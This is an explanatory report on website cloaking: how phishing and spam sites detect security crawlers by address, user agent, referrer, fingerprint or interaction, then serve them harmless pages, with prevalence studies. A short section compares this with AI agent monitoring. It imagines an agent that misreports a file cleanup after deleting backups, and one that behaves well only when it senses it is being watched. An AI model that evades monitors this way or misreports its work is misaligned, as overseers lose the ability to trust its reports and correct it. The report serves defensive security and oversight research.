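# Cloaking against security crawlers and its lessons for monitoring AI agents

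## What cloaking is and why an automated check can be shown a different page

Cloaking means serving harmless content to a suspected checker and different, usually harmful, content to the intended visitor from the same web address. The checker is normally a security crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages to decide whether they are harmful. Browser makers, search engines and advertising networks rely on these programs because the web has too many pages for people to inspect. Cloaking developed in the search-engine industry of the late 1990s. Many phishing sites, which imitate the login page of a bank or another company to steal passwords, now use it.

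Fortra's *The Chameleon Threat*, a security company's account of attacks it tracked in the second quarter of 2026, describes a cloaking campaign against bank customers. The attackers registered domain names resembling those of banks and pushed them to the top of Google and Bing results for searches such as a bank's name followed by "customer portal". A customer who clicks one of these links in the search results gets a close copy of the bank's login page. If someone reports the link and an analyst runs it through a scanner, the scanner requests the page directly, and the server returns an error page or a notice that the site is offline. The domain keeps its clean reputation score, and the analyst may well close the ticket as a false alarm. Markovic (2026), in *Fake bank websites play dead to evade security scanners*, reproduces Fortra's screenshots of a single domain reached directly and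 through search results. Fortra also reports that such cases rose by more than 40% over the quarter, but it gives no counts behind the percentage and sells a service against the problem, so the evidence for the trend is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism.

### What a request reveals

When someone clicks a link, the browser looks up the network address of the site's server, connects to it and sends a request for the page. The server's software composes a reply at that moment, and the site's owner decides what that reply contains. A web address therefore identifies where to send a request, though people commonly treat it as the name of a fixed document, which is harmless for many purposes.

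The request also carries information about the client that sent it. The server needs the client's network address to reply, and the server's owner can usually work out the country and the kind of network from that address. The user agent is text naming the client's browser and operating system. The referrer identifies the page the visitor came from. A client can put anything it likes in the user agent and the referrer, but it cannot easily receive a reply at a network address it does not control, so the address is by far the hardest of the three to disguise.

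*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) classifies cloaking by the identifier the site checks, which is either one of these three or a record of earlier visits. Fortra's bank sites used the referrer. *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026) reports another campaign, in which more than 200 sites used the record of visits. They showed phishing content to first-time visitors and a fake notice of a suspended account to returning visitors. Anyone who returns, perhaps to gather evidence for a complaint, sees only the fake notice.

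A vantage point is the network and place from which a client requests a page, such as a data centre, a home connection or a mobile network. Crawlers often work from data centres and bank customers seldom do, so a site can identify a crawler from its vantage point alone. Cloaking is server-side when the web server decides from the incoming request which page to send, and client-side when code running in the visitor's browser decides. Client-side code can use information that no request contains, such as mouse movement (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021, *CrawlPhish*).

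Under server-side cloaking, the crawler receives neither the harmful page nor the rule that withheld it. Client-side cloaking sends the rule along with the page, so an analyst can read it, though attackers often scramble the code to make this difficult. By 2006, some spammers had found a way around this weakness. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes pages whose script only read the referrer in the browser and passed it to a server, which then chose what to show using a rule the analyst couldn't see.

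### A simple model

The content a site shows a client can be written as f(c), where c is the client's context and f is the rule the site's owner has set up. The context includes the client's network address, user agent, referrer and earlier visits, the time of the request, the client's behaviour on the page, and anything else that might affect what it gets. Here f(c) means what ends up on the screen, not the file the server sends, so that the notation also covers client-side cloaking.

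A checker with context c1 sees the page f(c1), while a victim with context c2 sees f(c2). The checker applies its test V to the page it sees and reports V(f(c1)), but the victim, who is about to type a password, needs the result V(f(c2)).

Nothing about the first value settles the second. For any harmless page A and any harmful page B, the owner can choose a rule with f(c1) = A and f(c2) = B, provided only that the software can tell c1 from c2. That proviso is the sole constraint, and it is worth spelling out. The site never has the whole of c. It has some part of it, call it s(c), which reaches it through the request and through any code it runs in the browser. So f(c) must have the form r(s(c)) for some rule r. If s(c1) = s(c2), then f(c1) = f(c2), and the verdict on the checker's page holds for the victim's page as well. If the two signals differ, r may treat them differently, and the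 inference fails. (The rule may also involve chance. Zhang and colleagues found phishing pages that display their content at random, and against these, equal signals guarantee only equal odds.)

Wang and Ma wrote a program that went to spam pages directly but gave a search engine's address as the referrer. Every server-side cloaked page they tried it on returned its spam. The program did not resemble a human searcher in every respect, but it supplied the referrer those sites checked for. Imitating a searcher is harder for a crawler in general because it does not know which parts of its context a site's cloaking rule uses.

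The model also shows why a better detector does not solve the problem. Improving V does not change f(c1), so even a flawless V that receives an error page will correctly report an error page. *PhishParrot*, a 2025 paper on crawling cloaked sites, grants that the many systems that classify pages by their code or screenshots detect phishing well when the phishing content reaches them. It argues that their accuracy must nonetheless fall when they keep visiting from the same or known environments.

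If a site's owner can tell the scanner from a victim, a clean verdict on that site is no evidence about the page the victim sees. Across many sites, a clean verdict is still some evidence of safety, because not every harmful site cloaks. Suppose 1,000 links are reported, half of them harmful, and the scanner never misjudges a page it receives. If 30% of the harmful sites cloak successfully, the scanner passes 500 harmless links and 150 harmful ones, so the chance that a passed link is harmful is 150/650, or about 23%, down from 50% before the scan. If all the harmful sites cloak successfully, the chance stays at 50%. The scanner's own results cannot be used to tell which case applies, because a successfully cloaked site and a harmless one look the same in them.

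### What cloaking needs

An attacker who uses cloaking needs a usable difference between checker and victim, and a reason to exploit it. For phishing sites, the reason is largely blocklists, the lists of known harmful sites that browsers consult to warn users away. In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues call these lists inherently reactive, since a browser generally won't block a site until the list's operator has verified what it is. Cloaking delays or prevents that verification while the site keeps collecting passwords. Fortra puts the life of the poisoned search results in the campaign it described at days or even weeks.

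A signal can be useful to an attacker even if it mistakes many ordinary people for checkers. Let q be the probability that a visitor with a given signal is a checker, G the attacker's gain from showing the harmful page to a victim, and L the loss from showing it to a checker. Showing the harmful page is worthwhile when (1 − q)G > qL. If L is a hundred times G, the attacker does best to show the page only to groups in which fewer than about one visitor in a hundred is a checker, and to turn away everyone else, including real victims. This seems to be roughly what happened in Fortra's case, where a customer who typed the address by hand got the same dead page as the scanners. A crawler that differs only slightly from ordinary visitors may therefore still be turned away.

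### Harmless variation

An honest shop can use the same signals, and often does. A split view occurs when two clients request the same thing and receive different content, whether for good or bad reasons, and good reasons are common. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues) lists personalisation, adaptation to the visitor's location and layouts that suit the screen, and gives the example of a newspaper that sends phones to a mobile edition. A crawler that treated every split view as an attack would wrongly flag many honest sites.

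Some of this variation helps the crawler. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison checked by hand about 1,000 cases in which a site had sent different content to crawlers and browsers. Some sites left out of the crawler's copy the session identifiers that distinguish users, which would have made an unchanged page look new at each visit. Others left out advertising links, which kept the search engine from counting paid links as recommendations. Wu and Davison call any difference between the crawler's copy and the browser's "syntactic cloaking", and reserve "semantic cloaking" for differences in meaning that are likely to deceive a ranking algorithm. Syntactic cloaking is close to what this report calls split view.

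Pages also change for reasons unrelated to who requests them. Wu and Davison mention a college homepage that features a different faculty member each time it loads. A crawler and a browser would receive different copies of that page, as would two identical browsers.

Definitions of cloaking differ. *PhishParrot* applies the word to any technology that displays different content depending on the source of the access, which taken literally includes a newspaper's mobile edition. Google's spam policies for web search require an "intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". The narrower definition is surely more helpful, but it is harder for a crawler to apply, because the crawler can only collect copies of a page and has to infer intent from the kind of difference it finds between them.

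A fair guide is to ask what the owner would lose if the checker saw the other version. The newspaper would lose nothing if a crawler received the mobile edition, and any crawler that presents itself as a phone will receive it. The phishing site would soon be on a blocklist if a crawler saw the page meant for victims. Some cases remain unclear, such as a site that turns away all automated visitors to save bandwidth. It produces a split view and keeps security crawlers out, even though it has nothing harmful to hide.

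### From search spam to phishing

The search-optimisation trade was using the word "cloaking" by 1999, according to Wang and colleagues. Text that ranked well was often quite unlike the page a client wanted people to see, so firms sent one to the crawler and the other to the public, and did so fairly openly. By 2006 spammers were also using cloaking to hide from investigators. Wang and Ma documented a single address on a University of Virginia student website that showed search crawlers a page stuffed with keywords, people arriving from search results a page of links for buying drugs, and anyone who went there directly a false "not found" page. Other spam pages of the time carried a false notice that they had already been deleted for abuse, much like the suspended-account notice on the 2026 bank sites. Hundreds of the pages Wang and Ma found led to malicious software, not just to advertising.

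In advertising, the site owner pays for a place and then has to get past the network's review. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) treats search results and search advertisements as one problem because in both, the owner prepares a benign version for the search engine and a malicious one for users. By then cloaking was also a commercial product. Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages from underground sellers, priced from $167 to $13,188. Researchers turned to cloaking in phishing rather late. *Inside a Phisher's Mind* examined phishing kits, ready-made packages of files for setting up a fake login site, from 2016 to mid-2017 and analysed their server-side filters. Oest and colleagues still wrote afterwards that cloaking in phishing had only recently come under scrutiny. The campaign that Fortra describes combines search cloaking with phishing. It used a manipulated search ranking to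 draw visitors to a fake bank login page, and filtered them with the referrer check that Wang and Ma described twenty years earlier.

### Monitors for AI agents

A related problem may arise for software that monitors AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing or running code. It acts largely through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A monitor automatically inspects the agent's behaviour and flags what looks harmful. An observation channel is one source of evidence about that behaviour, such as the agent's final output, its tool calls or a log of changed files.

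A monitor that reads only one channel is in something like the position of a crawler with one vantage point. Suppose an agent is given the job of tidying a company's files. The agent reports in its final message that the work is done, but the log of changed files shows that it also deleted the backups. A monitor that reads only final messages will pass this run, because the message would look the same if the backups had survived. This can happen without any deception, so the likeness to a phishing site is loose. It becomes closer if the agent's behaviour depends on signs that somebody is testing or watching it. The agent's behaviour then varies with context, as a cloaked page does, and good behaviour in a recognisable test does not establish good behaviour in ordinary use.

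## How a website tells a security crawler from a visitor

Suppose a customer who has tapped a search result on a phone and a security crawler in a data centre both request the same fake bank page. The site's software has to tell them apart using information that arrives in stages. It gets the network address when the client connects, and then the request, which carries the user agent, the referrer and any cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser and gets back on later visits). If the server replies with a page that contains code, the code can examine the browser and then wait to see what the visitor does.

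At any of these stages, the site's owner can decide whether a request comes from a crawler or a visitor. Waiting provides more evidence but reveals more to a possible crawler.

### Ten packages taken apart

Much of what researchers know about how websites tell crawlers from visitors comes from Invernizzi and colleagues, who in 2016 took apart ten cloaking packages obtained from underground sellers. They had searched underground forums for discussions of cloaking software and picked the most popular products. Forum members mentioned the leading package 623 times and the least discussed one twice. Some packages were simple plug-ins for the blogging software WordPress. Those costing more than $3,500 put a program between the visitor and the site to decide what each visitor would receive, and gave the buyer a control panel for managing it.

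The following table summarises the abilities that the study lists for the six most sophisticated packages. It counts the order of a visitor's actions as interaction, whereas Invernizzi and colleagues class that as context.

| Kind of signal | What the package can check | Packages out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Network address | 6 |
| Network | Name registered for the address (reverse DNS) | 4 |
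| Network | Location | 4 |
| Browser | User agent | 6 |
| Browser | Whether the browser runs JavaScript, the language of code in web pages | 3 |
| Browser | Whether the browser runs Flash, an old animation plug-in | 0 |
| Context | Referrer | 6 |
| Context | Search keywords | 2 |
| Context | Time since the last visit | 2 |
| Interaction | Order of actions | 2 |

All six packages check the IP address, user agent and referrer, which a server has before it responds. Beyond these, one package has every ability in the table except the Flash check, while another adds only reverse DNS. Despite these differences, Invernizzi and colleagues saw the packages converge on a fixed set of signals, which may mean that developers copy whatever works. The researchers do not claim that criminals use these particular products widely.

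### The network address

The simplest way to use a visitor's IP address is to look it up in a list of known crawlers. Four of the ten packages came with such a list, and the others let the buyer supply one. Three of the four carried the same list, which a separate service sold for $350 a year and updated twice a day. Of its 54,166 addresses, 40% belonged to Bing, 28% to Yahoo and 10% to Google. Subscribers could send the service the address and request data of every visitor to their own sites, so a crawler noticed on one site could be blocked on many. The service seems to have missed some crawlers, because Invernizzi and colleagues later learned that some of the sites they had crawled relied on the list, yet their crawlers' addresses never appeared on it.

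The fourth list was much larger and did not update itself. It covered 51,713,860 addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including 42 hosting providers, 30 security companies, 27 internet providers and 9 search companies. It was less thorough than its size suggests. About 70% of the addresses belonged to two domain registrars and two academic institutions, largely because the list included the whole of the enormous blocks controlled by universities such as MIT. Security companies accounted for about 1%. The list shared only two network ranges with the subscription list, both Google's. This fits their different purposes, since the subscription list served people who wanted to manipulate search rankings and the larger one served people hiding from security companies and researchers.

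If a crawler's address is on no list, four of the ten packages try reverse DNS, which looks up the name that the address's owner has registered for it. That name may well include "googlebot". Some packages add any crawler they catch this way to their own list. The phishing kits in *Inside a Phisher's Mind* checked the name more loosely, for fragments such as "phish", "spam" or ".edu". This check needs an extra lookup for every request, which slows the site down for victims too.

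A website can also check who owns the visitor's network. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, studied 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. One kit looks up the visitor's internet provider and blocks anyone whose provider has "University" in its name. The kit's author does not need to know which universities study phishing or which addresses they currently use, but the check also blocks students on those networks.

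Another kit in the same collection filters visitors by location, admitting only those from South Africa, presumably because its intended victims live there. Many kits also block virtual private networks, which relay a person's traffic through another address. Ousat and colleagues suggest that kits do this because researchers use these services to disguise their crawlers and because the services hide a visitor's real country. Sites can also use location to make a message more persuasive. Invernizzi and colleagues found a site that looked like an unused domain from outside the United States but showed visitors inside the country a message addressed to customers of their own internet provider.

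### The browser

All six packages check the user agent. A client can write anything there, but the check works because reputable search crawlers identify themselves, using names their operators publish. It also turns away few victims, since hardly any bank customer uses a browser that identifies itself as Googlebot. A rule that is too broad does turn some away. For example, a rule that matches the word "google" also catches people who open the page through Google's translation service. Only one of the ten packages made an exception for them.

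Some ordinary websites refuse automated browsers because of how the browsers describe themselves. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with automated browsers. Many such sites use commercial services to block unwanted automated traffic, and these services, like a cloaking site, must tell automated visitors from people. About 15% of the sites refused Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, when it ran "headless", meaning without a visible window. About 7% refused it when it ran with a window. The headless browser identified itself as headless in its user agent and in one other line of the request. The researchers changed both lines to match those of the windowed browser and revisited 798 sites that had refused only the headless version. Of the 784 that responded, 590 now delivered a page. Three quarters of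 these refusals therefore depended only on the browser's description of itself. The rest must have had another basis, such as code in the page or technical details of the encrypted connection.

Once a page arrives, its code can test the browser directly. The most basic test is whether the code runs at all, because a simple crawler downloads files without executing them. A crawler built on a real browser passes that test, so the code may then take a browser fingerprint, a set of browser and device traits, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, that together help to recognise a client. The code can also look for traces that automation tools leave in a browser. Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of the sites they could examine looked for at least one trace whose only use is to reveal automation. Some still looked for discontinued tools. The 46% figure measures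 how many of these sites have the means to detect automation, but a site that detects it does not necessarily block anyone.

The packages from 2016 had nothing so elaborate built in, though one let its buyer add fingerprinting code. Invernizzi and colleagues attribute this to economics, since a developer has no reason to build a harder check while the easy ones still satisfy customers. Their study therefore shows what was enough to evade the crawlers of the time, and attackers could have done considerably more.

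### Context and behaviour

The referrer shows where a visitor came from. By default, the packages show a visitor the real content only if the referrer names a major search engine, as Fortra's bank sites did. Two packages also checked the search terms, which search engines used to include in the referrer. The operator supplied lists of wanted and unwanted words, and a visitor whose search contained an unwanted word, or none of the wanted ones, got the harmless page. This check was already becoming less useful by 2016, because Google had stopped passing on the search terms of people who were logged in.

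Two packages recorded visitors' IP addresses and treated anyone who returned within 24 hours as a crawler. A researcher who loads a page twice within that period to compare the copies therefore needs a second address. Otherwise, the second copy will be harmless even if the first was malicious.

Two packages could also check the order of actions. When a visitor opens the first page, the site sets a cookie that expires within minutes. A person who clicks through to the next page still has the cookie. A crawler often queues the link and opens it later, perhaps from a different machine, so it arrives without a valid cookie. No single request looks suspicious, but the crawler can be detected because it queues links, a method its operator probably chose for efficiency.

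*CrawlPhish*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what code in the browser can check. It examines the code of phishing sites and sorts their client-side checks into eight types under three headings: user interaction, fingerprinting and bot behaviour.

User interaction checks hold back the phishing page until the visitor does something. One kind uses a pop-up, and the visitor has to dismiss a message box or agree to receive notifications from the site. Automation tools could easily close a message box, but the leading ones did not support notification requests at the time, and some phishers switched to those. A second kind waits for the mouse to move, and a third waits for a click in a particular place, often on an imitation of the "I'm not a robot" test that legitimate sites use. These checks are difficult for a crawler because its operator has to anticipate the required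 action, whereas a person tends to perform it out of habit, as many do when they move the mouse while waiting for a page to load.

The fingerprinting group consists of checks on cookies, the referrer and the user agent. A server can also read the last two from the request, but here code in the browser reads them. The cookie check works because some security crawlers turn cookies off to keep their visits separate. Zhang and colleagues use "fingerprinting" more narrowly than most writers, who would include fonts and screen sizes.

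Bot behaviour techniques use timing or randomisation. A page may show its phishing content only at certain hours, or load so slowly that a crawler times out before the content appears. With randomisation, the code draws a random number and shows the phishing content only if the number passes a threshold, so the check uses no information about the visitor. If the content appears with probability p on each visit, a crawler that makes n independent visits misses it every time with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.5, a crawler misses the content half the time with one visit and about 3% of the time with five. Half the victims also don't see it on their first visit. The method is therefore worthwhile only against crawlers that rarely return, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phishers who use it know this.

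Interaction checks could also turn away an attacker's intended victims. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid a harmless line of text behind three of these checks and asked paid volunteers to report what they saw. All 879 people with usable answers saw the text behind the mouse check, and 98% saw it behind the imitation robot test. Only 43% saw it behind the notification request, mostly because the others refused permission. The mouse check is nearly ideal for an attacker, since it stops any crawler that does not simulate a mouse and turned away nobody in the study. But the volunteers were paid to look at the page, and ordinary visitors might be less patient.

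### Delivering the split

Once the software has classified a visitor, it has to show the right content. Invernizzi and colleagues found three ways of doing this.

A website can show visitors and crawlers different pages by redirecting one of them, which makes the browser load a different address. Search-spam sites often redirect the visitor to a shop and leave the crawler on a page full of keywords. Some of the phishing kits that Ousat and colleagues describe instead redirect the suspected crawler to Google or an unrelated website.

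The site can instead change the page while keeping the same address. The server may assemble a different version, or code may add something after the page loads. The difference can be as small as one extra button or image. Invernizzi and colleagues describe a subtitle website that added an element for visitors on Android phones who came from another page. The element was sometimes an advertisement for a legitimate app and sometimes a fake system notification that led to a dubious one.

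The third way is to send the crawler an error message, such as "not found", while everyone else gets a working page. This helps the attacker because an error gives the crawler nothing to examine, and because errors are very common on the web for innocent reasons.

How a site cloaked depended on whether its traffic came from search results or advertisements. Among the cloaked pages that Invernizzi and colleagues identified in Google's search results, about 64% used a redirect, 22% changed the page and 15% returned an error. Among cloaked advertisements, 61% changed the page, 27% used a redirect and 13% returned an error. Invernizzi and colleagues describe changing the page as the less conspicuous option. A detector that looks only for redirects would find most of the cloaking in the search sample but miss most of it in the advertisements.

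### Known crawlers and odd visitors

The checks described so far use two kinds of rule. A blocklist rule rejects visitors that match crawlers somebody has already identified, and admits everyone else. An anomaly rule rejects visitors that don't fit a description of an ordinary visitor, or whose traits contradict one another. Either kind can use the same signal. The cloaking packages require a referrer from a search engine, which is a crude description of the expected visitor. The phishing kits in *Inside a Phisher's Mind* instead reject referrers that name particular security companies. The paper suggests that the phishers were guessing at these referrers, because the rules list only the companies' main public websites.

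Blocklist rules turn away few victims and are easy to copy. Most kits in a survey cited by *PhishParrot* check the visitor's address, and most check the user agent. Ousat and colleagues counted about 5.1 million blocked addresses and ranges in the kits they studied, but only 452,717 were distinct, so the average entry appears about eleven times. A third of the kits block the same small communications cooperative, for which the lists contain only two addresses. So many criminals probably didn't choose that entry independently. Copied lists also go out of date. *Inside a Phisher's Mind* found that phishers had last edited most of their filter files more than a year before using them, and that older files named companies that had since closed or merged. The PhishPrint study of security crawlers showed that lists can also hold browser fingerprints, but a list covers only crawlers that someone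 has already seen.

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much bot traffic a list can miss, in this case when honest websites try to detect bots. The researchers bought visits from 20 services that sell fake traffic and gave each service its own secret URL on a test site, so they could be sure that the 507,080 requests they recorded came from bots. Lists of suspicious IP addresses covered only about 16% of the traffic. Lists of whole networks, such as those of cloud companies, covered 83%, but real people use some of those networks too.

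Venugopalan and colleagues instead proposed anomaly rules based on the limited variety of real devices. Each phone model has a certain screen and processor, so real visitors produce a limited number of combinations of any two traits. Bots that alter their fingerprints produce many more, including some that no real device has. The researchers counted the combinations for each pair of traits, looked for pairs with more combinations than expected, and derived rules from the impossible combinations. They also looked for changes between visits in traits that should stay the same on one device, such as the number of processor cores. The rules caught nearly half of the bot traffic that two commercial detectors had let through, and correctly passed 96.84% of requests from real users.

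The remaining 3% or so are real people whom the rules would wrongly flag. Losing that many customers would be serious for a legitimate shop, but it would matter little to a phishing site's owner, who may lose the whole site if one crawler gets in. Anomaly rules therefore suit cloaking sites better than they suit the legitimate sites for which researchers developed them.

A website can detect a crawler from a contradiction between just two signals. In 2011 Wang and colleagues followed one Google result for a celebrity's name. Google's crawler had received a page stuffed with text about the celebrity, but when the researchers clicked the result on a Windows computer, they landed on a page promoting fake antivirus software. When they tried again from their own address with a search crawler's user agent, the site sent them to its harmless home page, so the false user agent had made their disguise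 worse. A crawler's operator can get past a blocklist by moving to an unlisted address, but getting past an anomaly rule requires every trait the operator changes to agree with those left unchanged.

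## How common cloaking is

Nobody has measured how common cloaking is across the web. Researchers look for it where they expect to find it: in search results for goods that scammers like to sell, among reported phishing sites, and in the code of phishing kits. The shares they report range from a quarter of one per cent to almost 97%, and much of that variation comes from differences in where and how they looked.

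The table below gives the main measurements. Three of them are counts of phishing kits, which researchers make by searching the kits' code without visiting any live site. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) made one in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* while developing Spartacus, a browser extension that protects people by making them look like security crawlers. Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues (2022) made another in *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* to group kits by their methods of evasion.

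| Year published | Study | Population | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Wang and colleagues | Top 100 results for trending searches, March to early May 2011 | Compare the copies sent to a simulated searcher and a simulated Googlebot | Google 1.11%, Yahoo 0.84%, Bing 0.25% |
| 2011 | Wang and colleagues | Top 100 results for 230 pharmaceutical searches | Same | Google 9.4%, Yahoo 7.7%, Bing 4.0% |
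| 2016 | Invernizzi and colleagues | 115,071 Google search results for luxury goods | Compare the copies sent to 11 different crawler set-ups | 11.7% |
| 2016 | Invernizzi and colleagues | 20,506 Google advertisements for health products and mobile software | Same | 4.9% |
| 2021 | *CrawlPhish* | 112,005 reported phishing sites, 2018 and 2019 | Run the hidden parts of each page's code | 31.31% cloak client-side (23.32% in 2018, 33.70% in 2019) |
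| 2022 | Zhang, Sun and colleagues | 2,933 phishing kits | Search the code for visitor checks | 96.52% (2,831 kits) can cloak server-side |
| 2022 | Venturi and colleagues | 2,245 phishing kits | Search the code for evasion methods | 41% (920 kits) have at least one |
| 2026 | Ousat and colleagues | 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023 | Search the code for evasion methods | 46.1% block network addresses; 21.8% have no evasion at all |

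### Search results and advertisements

Wang and colleagues gathered trending search terms every four hours from sources such as Twitter and Google's list of popular searches. On Google, about 1% of the results for these terms used cloaking, compared with 9.4% of the results for medicines. The researchers attribute the difference to how long spammers have to raise a page's ranking. Interest in a trending topic soon passes, whereas a spammer can spend months promoting a page about Viagra.

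The share also varies widely among medicines. In Google, 61% of results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median pharmaceutical term. Among trending searches, Google's longer autocomplete suggestions returned 3.5 times as much cloaking as the popular searches they were based on, probably because fewer pages compete for the longer phrases. A researcher could therefore have reported 1%, 7% or 61% for Google in the same year. Wang and colleagues tracked large networks of spam pages that appeared in Google's and Yahoo's results but never in Bing's, and concluded that spammers were mostly not targeting Bing, so Bing's low figures do not show that it was better at catching cloaked pages.

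Invernizzi and colleagues searched for luxury brands and collected advertisements related to weight loss and popular mobile apps. They suggest that cloaking was rarer among the advertisements because advertisers must pay for placement. They also assume that Google was already removing some cloaked pages, so their sample includes only the ones it missed. If so, better detection by Google would lower both the 11.7% and 4.9% figures, even if attackers cloaked just as often.

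The same study estimated how often cloaked pages relied on each check by retraining its detector without the crawler set-ups that could pass that check. Checks for JavaScript were the most common, in 49.6% of cloaked advertisements and 22.4% of cloaked search results. Checks for Google's network address or user agent were next, at 20.7% and 14.3%, followed by checks for a click, at 18.0% and 10.6%.

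Later papers cite some of these numbers with a different meaning. Invernizzi and colleagues cite the 2011 study as estimating that 2.2% of Google's results for trending searches cloaked. In the original, 2.2% is the highest daily figure, from 12 April 2011, and is about twice the average.

### Phishing sites

*CrawlPhish* took its sites from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed of reported phishing addresses. Zhang and colleagues crawled 28,973 sites between June and December 2018 and another 100,000 between May and November 2019. They discarded sites that returned nothing, returned an error or turned out not to be phishing. Of the remaining 112,005 sites, 35,067 used client-side cloaking.

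Some of the 16,968 discarded sites may have been hiding from the crawler. The share of all crawled sites that used client-side cloaking would be about 27% if none of the discarded sites did and about 40% if all of them did. The true figure for the feed presumably lies between the two, and 31% is a reasonable summary of it.

The rise from 23.32% to 33.70% is too large to be a sampling accident. It came mainly from interaction checks, which wait for the visitor to do something. These appeared on roughly 9% of all the sites in 2018 and 21% in 2019. Fingerprinting checks rose from about 5% to 8%, while timing and randomisation checks fell from about 9% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues think that phishers prefer interaction checks because human behaviour is harder for crawlers to imitate than a browser's settings.

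It is less certain whether phishers in general changed their habits, because the study covers only two periods, separated by four months, and the mix of targets shifted. LinkedIn was the target of 38% of the cloaked sites in 2018 but was not among the top five targets in 2019, when Apple led with 22%. Zhang and colleagues warn that such changes may have skewed the results. A few widely used kits could also have changed the total, since a fifth of the 1,128 groups of related cloaking code accounted for about three quarters of the cloaked sites.

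To verify their findings, the researchers also analysed phishing sites that a security researcher had collected from public lists in late 2019. The next table compares the checks in the two collections. It divides pop-ups into message boxes and notification requests. Some sites use more than one check.

| Client-side check | Working Group feed, 2018–2019 | Public lists, late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Click in a particular place | 7,753 (22.1%) | 6,735 (22.8%) |
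| Timing | 6,945 (19.8%) | 4,987 (16.9%) |
| Message box | 6,027 (17.2%) | 7,641 (25.9%) |
| Mouse movement | 5,797 (16.5%) | 2,025 (6.9%) |
| Cookies | 4,395 (12.5%) | 2,912 (9.9%) |
| Referrer | 2,346 (6.7%) | 2,665 (9.0%) |
| Random display | 1,623 (4.6%) | 262 (0.9%) |
| Notification request | 1,521 (4.3%) | 1,233 (4.2%) |
| User agent | 1,396 (4.0%) | 1,056 (3.6%) |

Interaction checks are the most common type of cloaking in both collections, but the rates of individual checks differ. Mouse checks are more than twice as common in the Working Group's feed as in the public lists, even though both consist of reported phishing sites and cover overlapping periods.

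### Phishing kits

The 96.52% figure combines two collections. Zhang, Sun and colleagues took 512 kits from a public collection, phishunt.io, and 410 of them (80%) could cloak. The other 2,421 kits came from the network-equipment company Cisco, and all of them could cloak. Cisco's kits make up more than four fifths of the total, so they largely determine the combined figure. Because every Cisco kit could cloak, that collection was probably gathered in a way that favours kits with cloaking, and 80% is likely to be the better guide to how common cloaking is.

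Ousat and colleagues drew nearly half of their kits from the same public source and the rest from a security company. They found some form of evasion in 78% of the kits, a similar share, but they counted a trick that is not cloaking, because every visitor still gets the phishing page. The trick, found in 140 kits, copies the whole site to a random web address for each visitor so that a blocklist entry for one address does not cover the next. Individual checks were also less common in their kits. About 34% looked at the user agent, compared with 62% of the phishunt.io kits in the Spartacus study.

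Venturi and colleagues report by far the lowest figure for kits, and even that figure includes something other than cloaking. Nearly half of the 920 kits they call evasive contain a robots.txt file, a standard file used to ask search crawlers to stay away. A site that has only this file sends everyone the same page, so the share of kits that cloak may be below 41%. The way the kits were collected may explain part of the difference, because Venturi and colleagues kept every kit that an automatic script had harvested, including small ones with just the basic files for a fake site.

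All three counts measure what a kit can do. Whether it cloaks in practice depends on the buyer leaving the checks on and the kit's lists still matching the crawlers in use.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No measurement of recent cloaking is comparable with the older ones. Ousat and colleagues published the newest count of kits in 2026, but it includes none from after 2023. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of phishing sites written by AI models, uses a larger, newer collection of 4,409 kits gathered between July 2021 and March 2025. It examines how closely the kits for four brands resemble the real sites and whether they work, but does not report how many kits cloak.

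For *PhishParrot*, researchers visited 32,487 suspicious addresses in March 2025. VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about 90 security products, classed 15,309 of them as phishing sites. The best of three detectors identified 61.9% of these phishing sites when an ordinary crawler visited them, and 95.0% when the crawler adapted its browser and network to each site. The share of sites that cloak may differ from this gap of 33 percentage points. Some cloaked sites will have defeated both crawlers, and others may have looked harmless to VirusTotal too and been counted as harmless. The detector can also give different verdicts on two visits for reasons unrelated to cloaking.

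In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues (2026) searched for fake shops aimed at Japanese customers. They treat cloaking as one of several reasons a page may not load properly and evaluate only the pages their crawler fetched successfully, so their results don't show how common cloaking is.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The best-known figures on cloaking don't show a trend over time, because each measures something different. They are 1% in 2011, 12% in 2016, 31% in 2018 and 2019, and 97% in 2022.

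Estimates of how common cloaking is depend on whether they count search results, phishing sites or phishing kits. Wang and colleagues count a page again each time it appears for another search, which is sensible if the aim is to know what searchers encounter. A count of kits gives a kit used on a thousand sites the same weight as one that nobody used. Suppose nine out of ten kits can cloak, but the tenth, which can't, runs half of all phishing sites. The cloaking rate is then 90% for kits and at most 50% for sites. Both figures are correct, but comparing one year's figure for kits with another year's figure for sites would show a rise or fall even if cloaking hadn't changed.

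The samples also come from places where researchers expected abuse, and they over-represent different kinds of cloaking. Search results contain the cloaked pages that the search engine failed to remove. A phishing feed contains only cloaked sites that somebody has identified, so it would miss a site that fooled everyone. Zhang and colleagues argue that the feed should still be fairly representative, because cloaking usually delays detection rather than preventing it and people also find phishing sites by hand. That seems plausible for most sites, though researchers cannot confirm it from the feed itself.

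The largest difficulty is that a study finds only the cloaking its own crawler can trigger. The 2011 study's crawler did not run JavaScript, so it would have missed a site that showed its scam only to browsers that did. Such a site would have sent harmless pages to both the simulated searcher and the simulated Googlebot. The study also excluded pages that returned an error to either visitor, so it would have missed any site that cloaked by sending the crawler an error.

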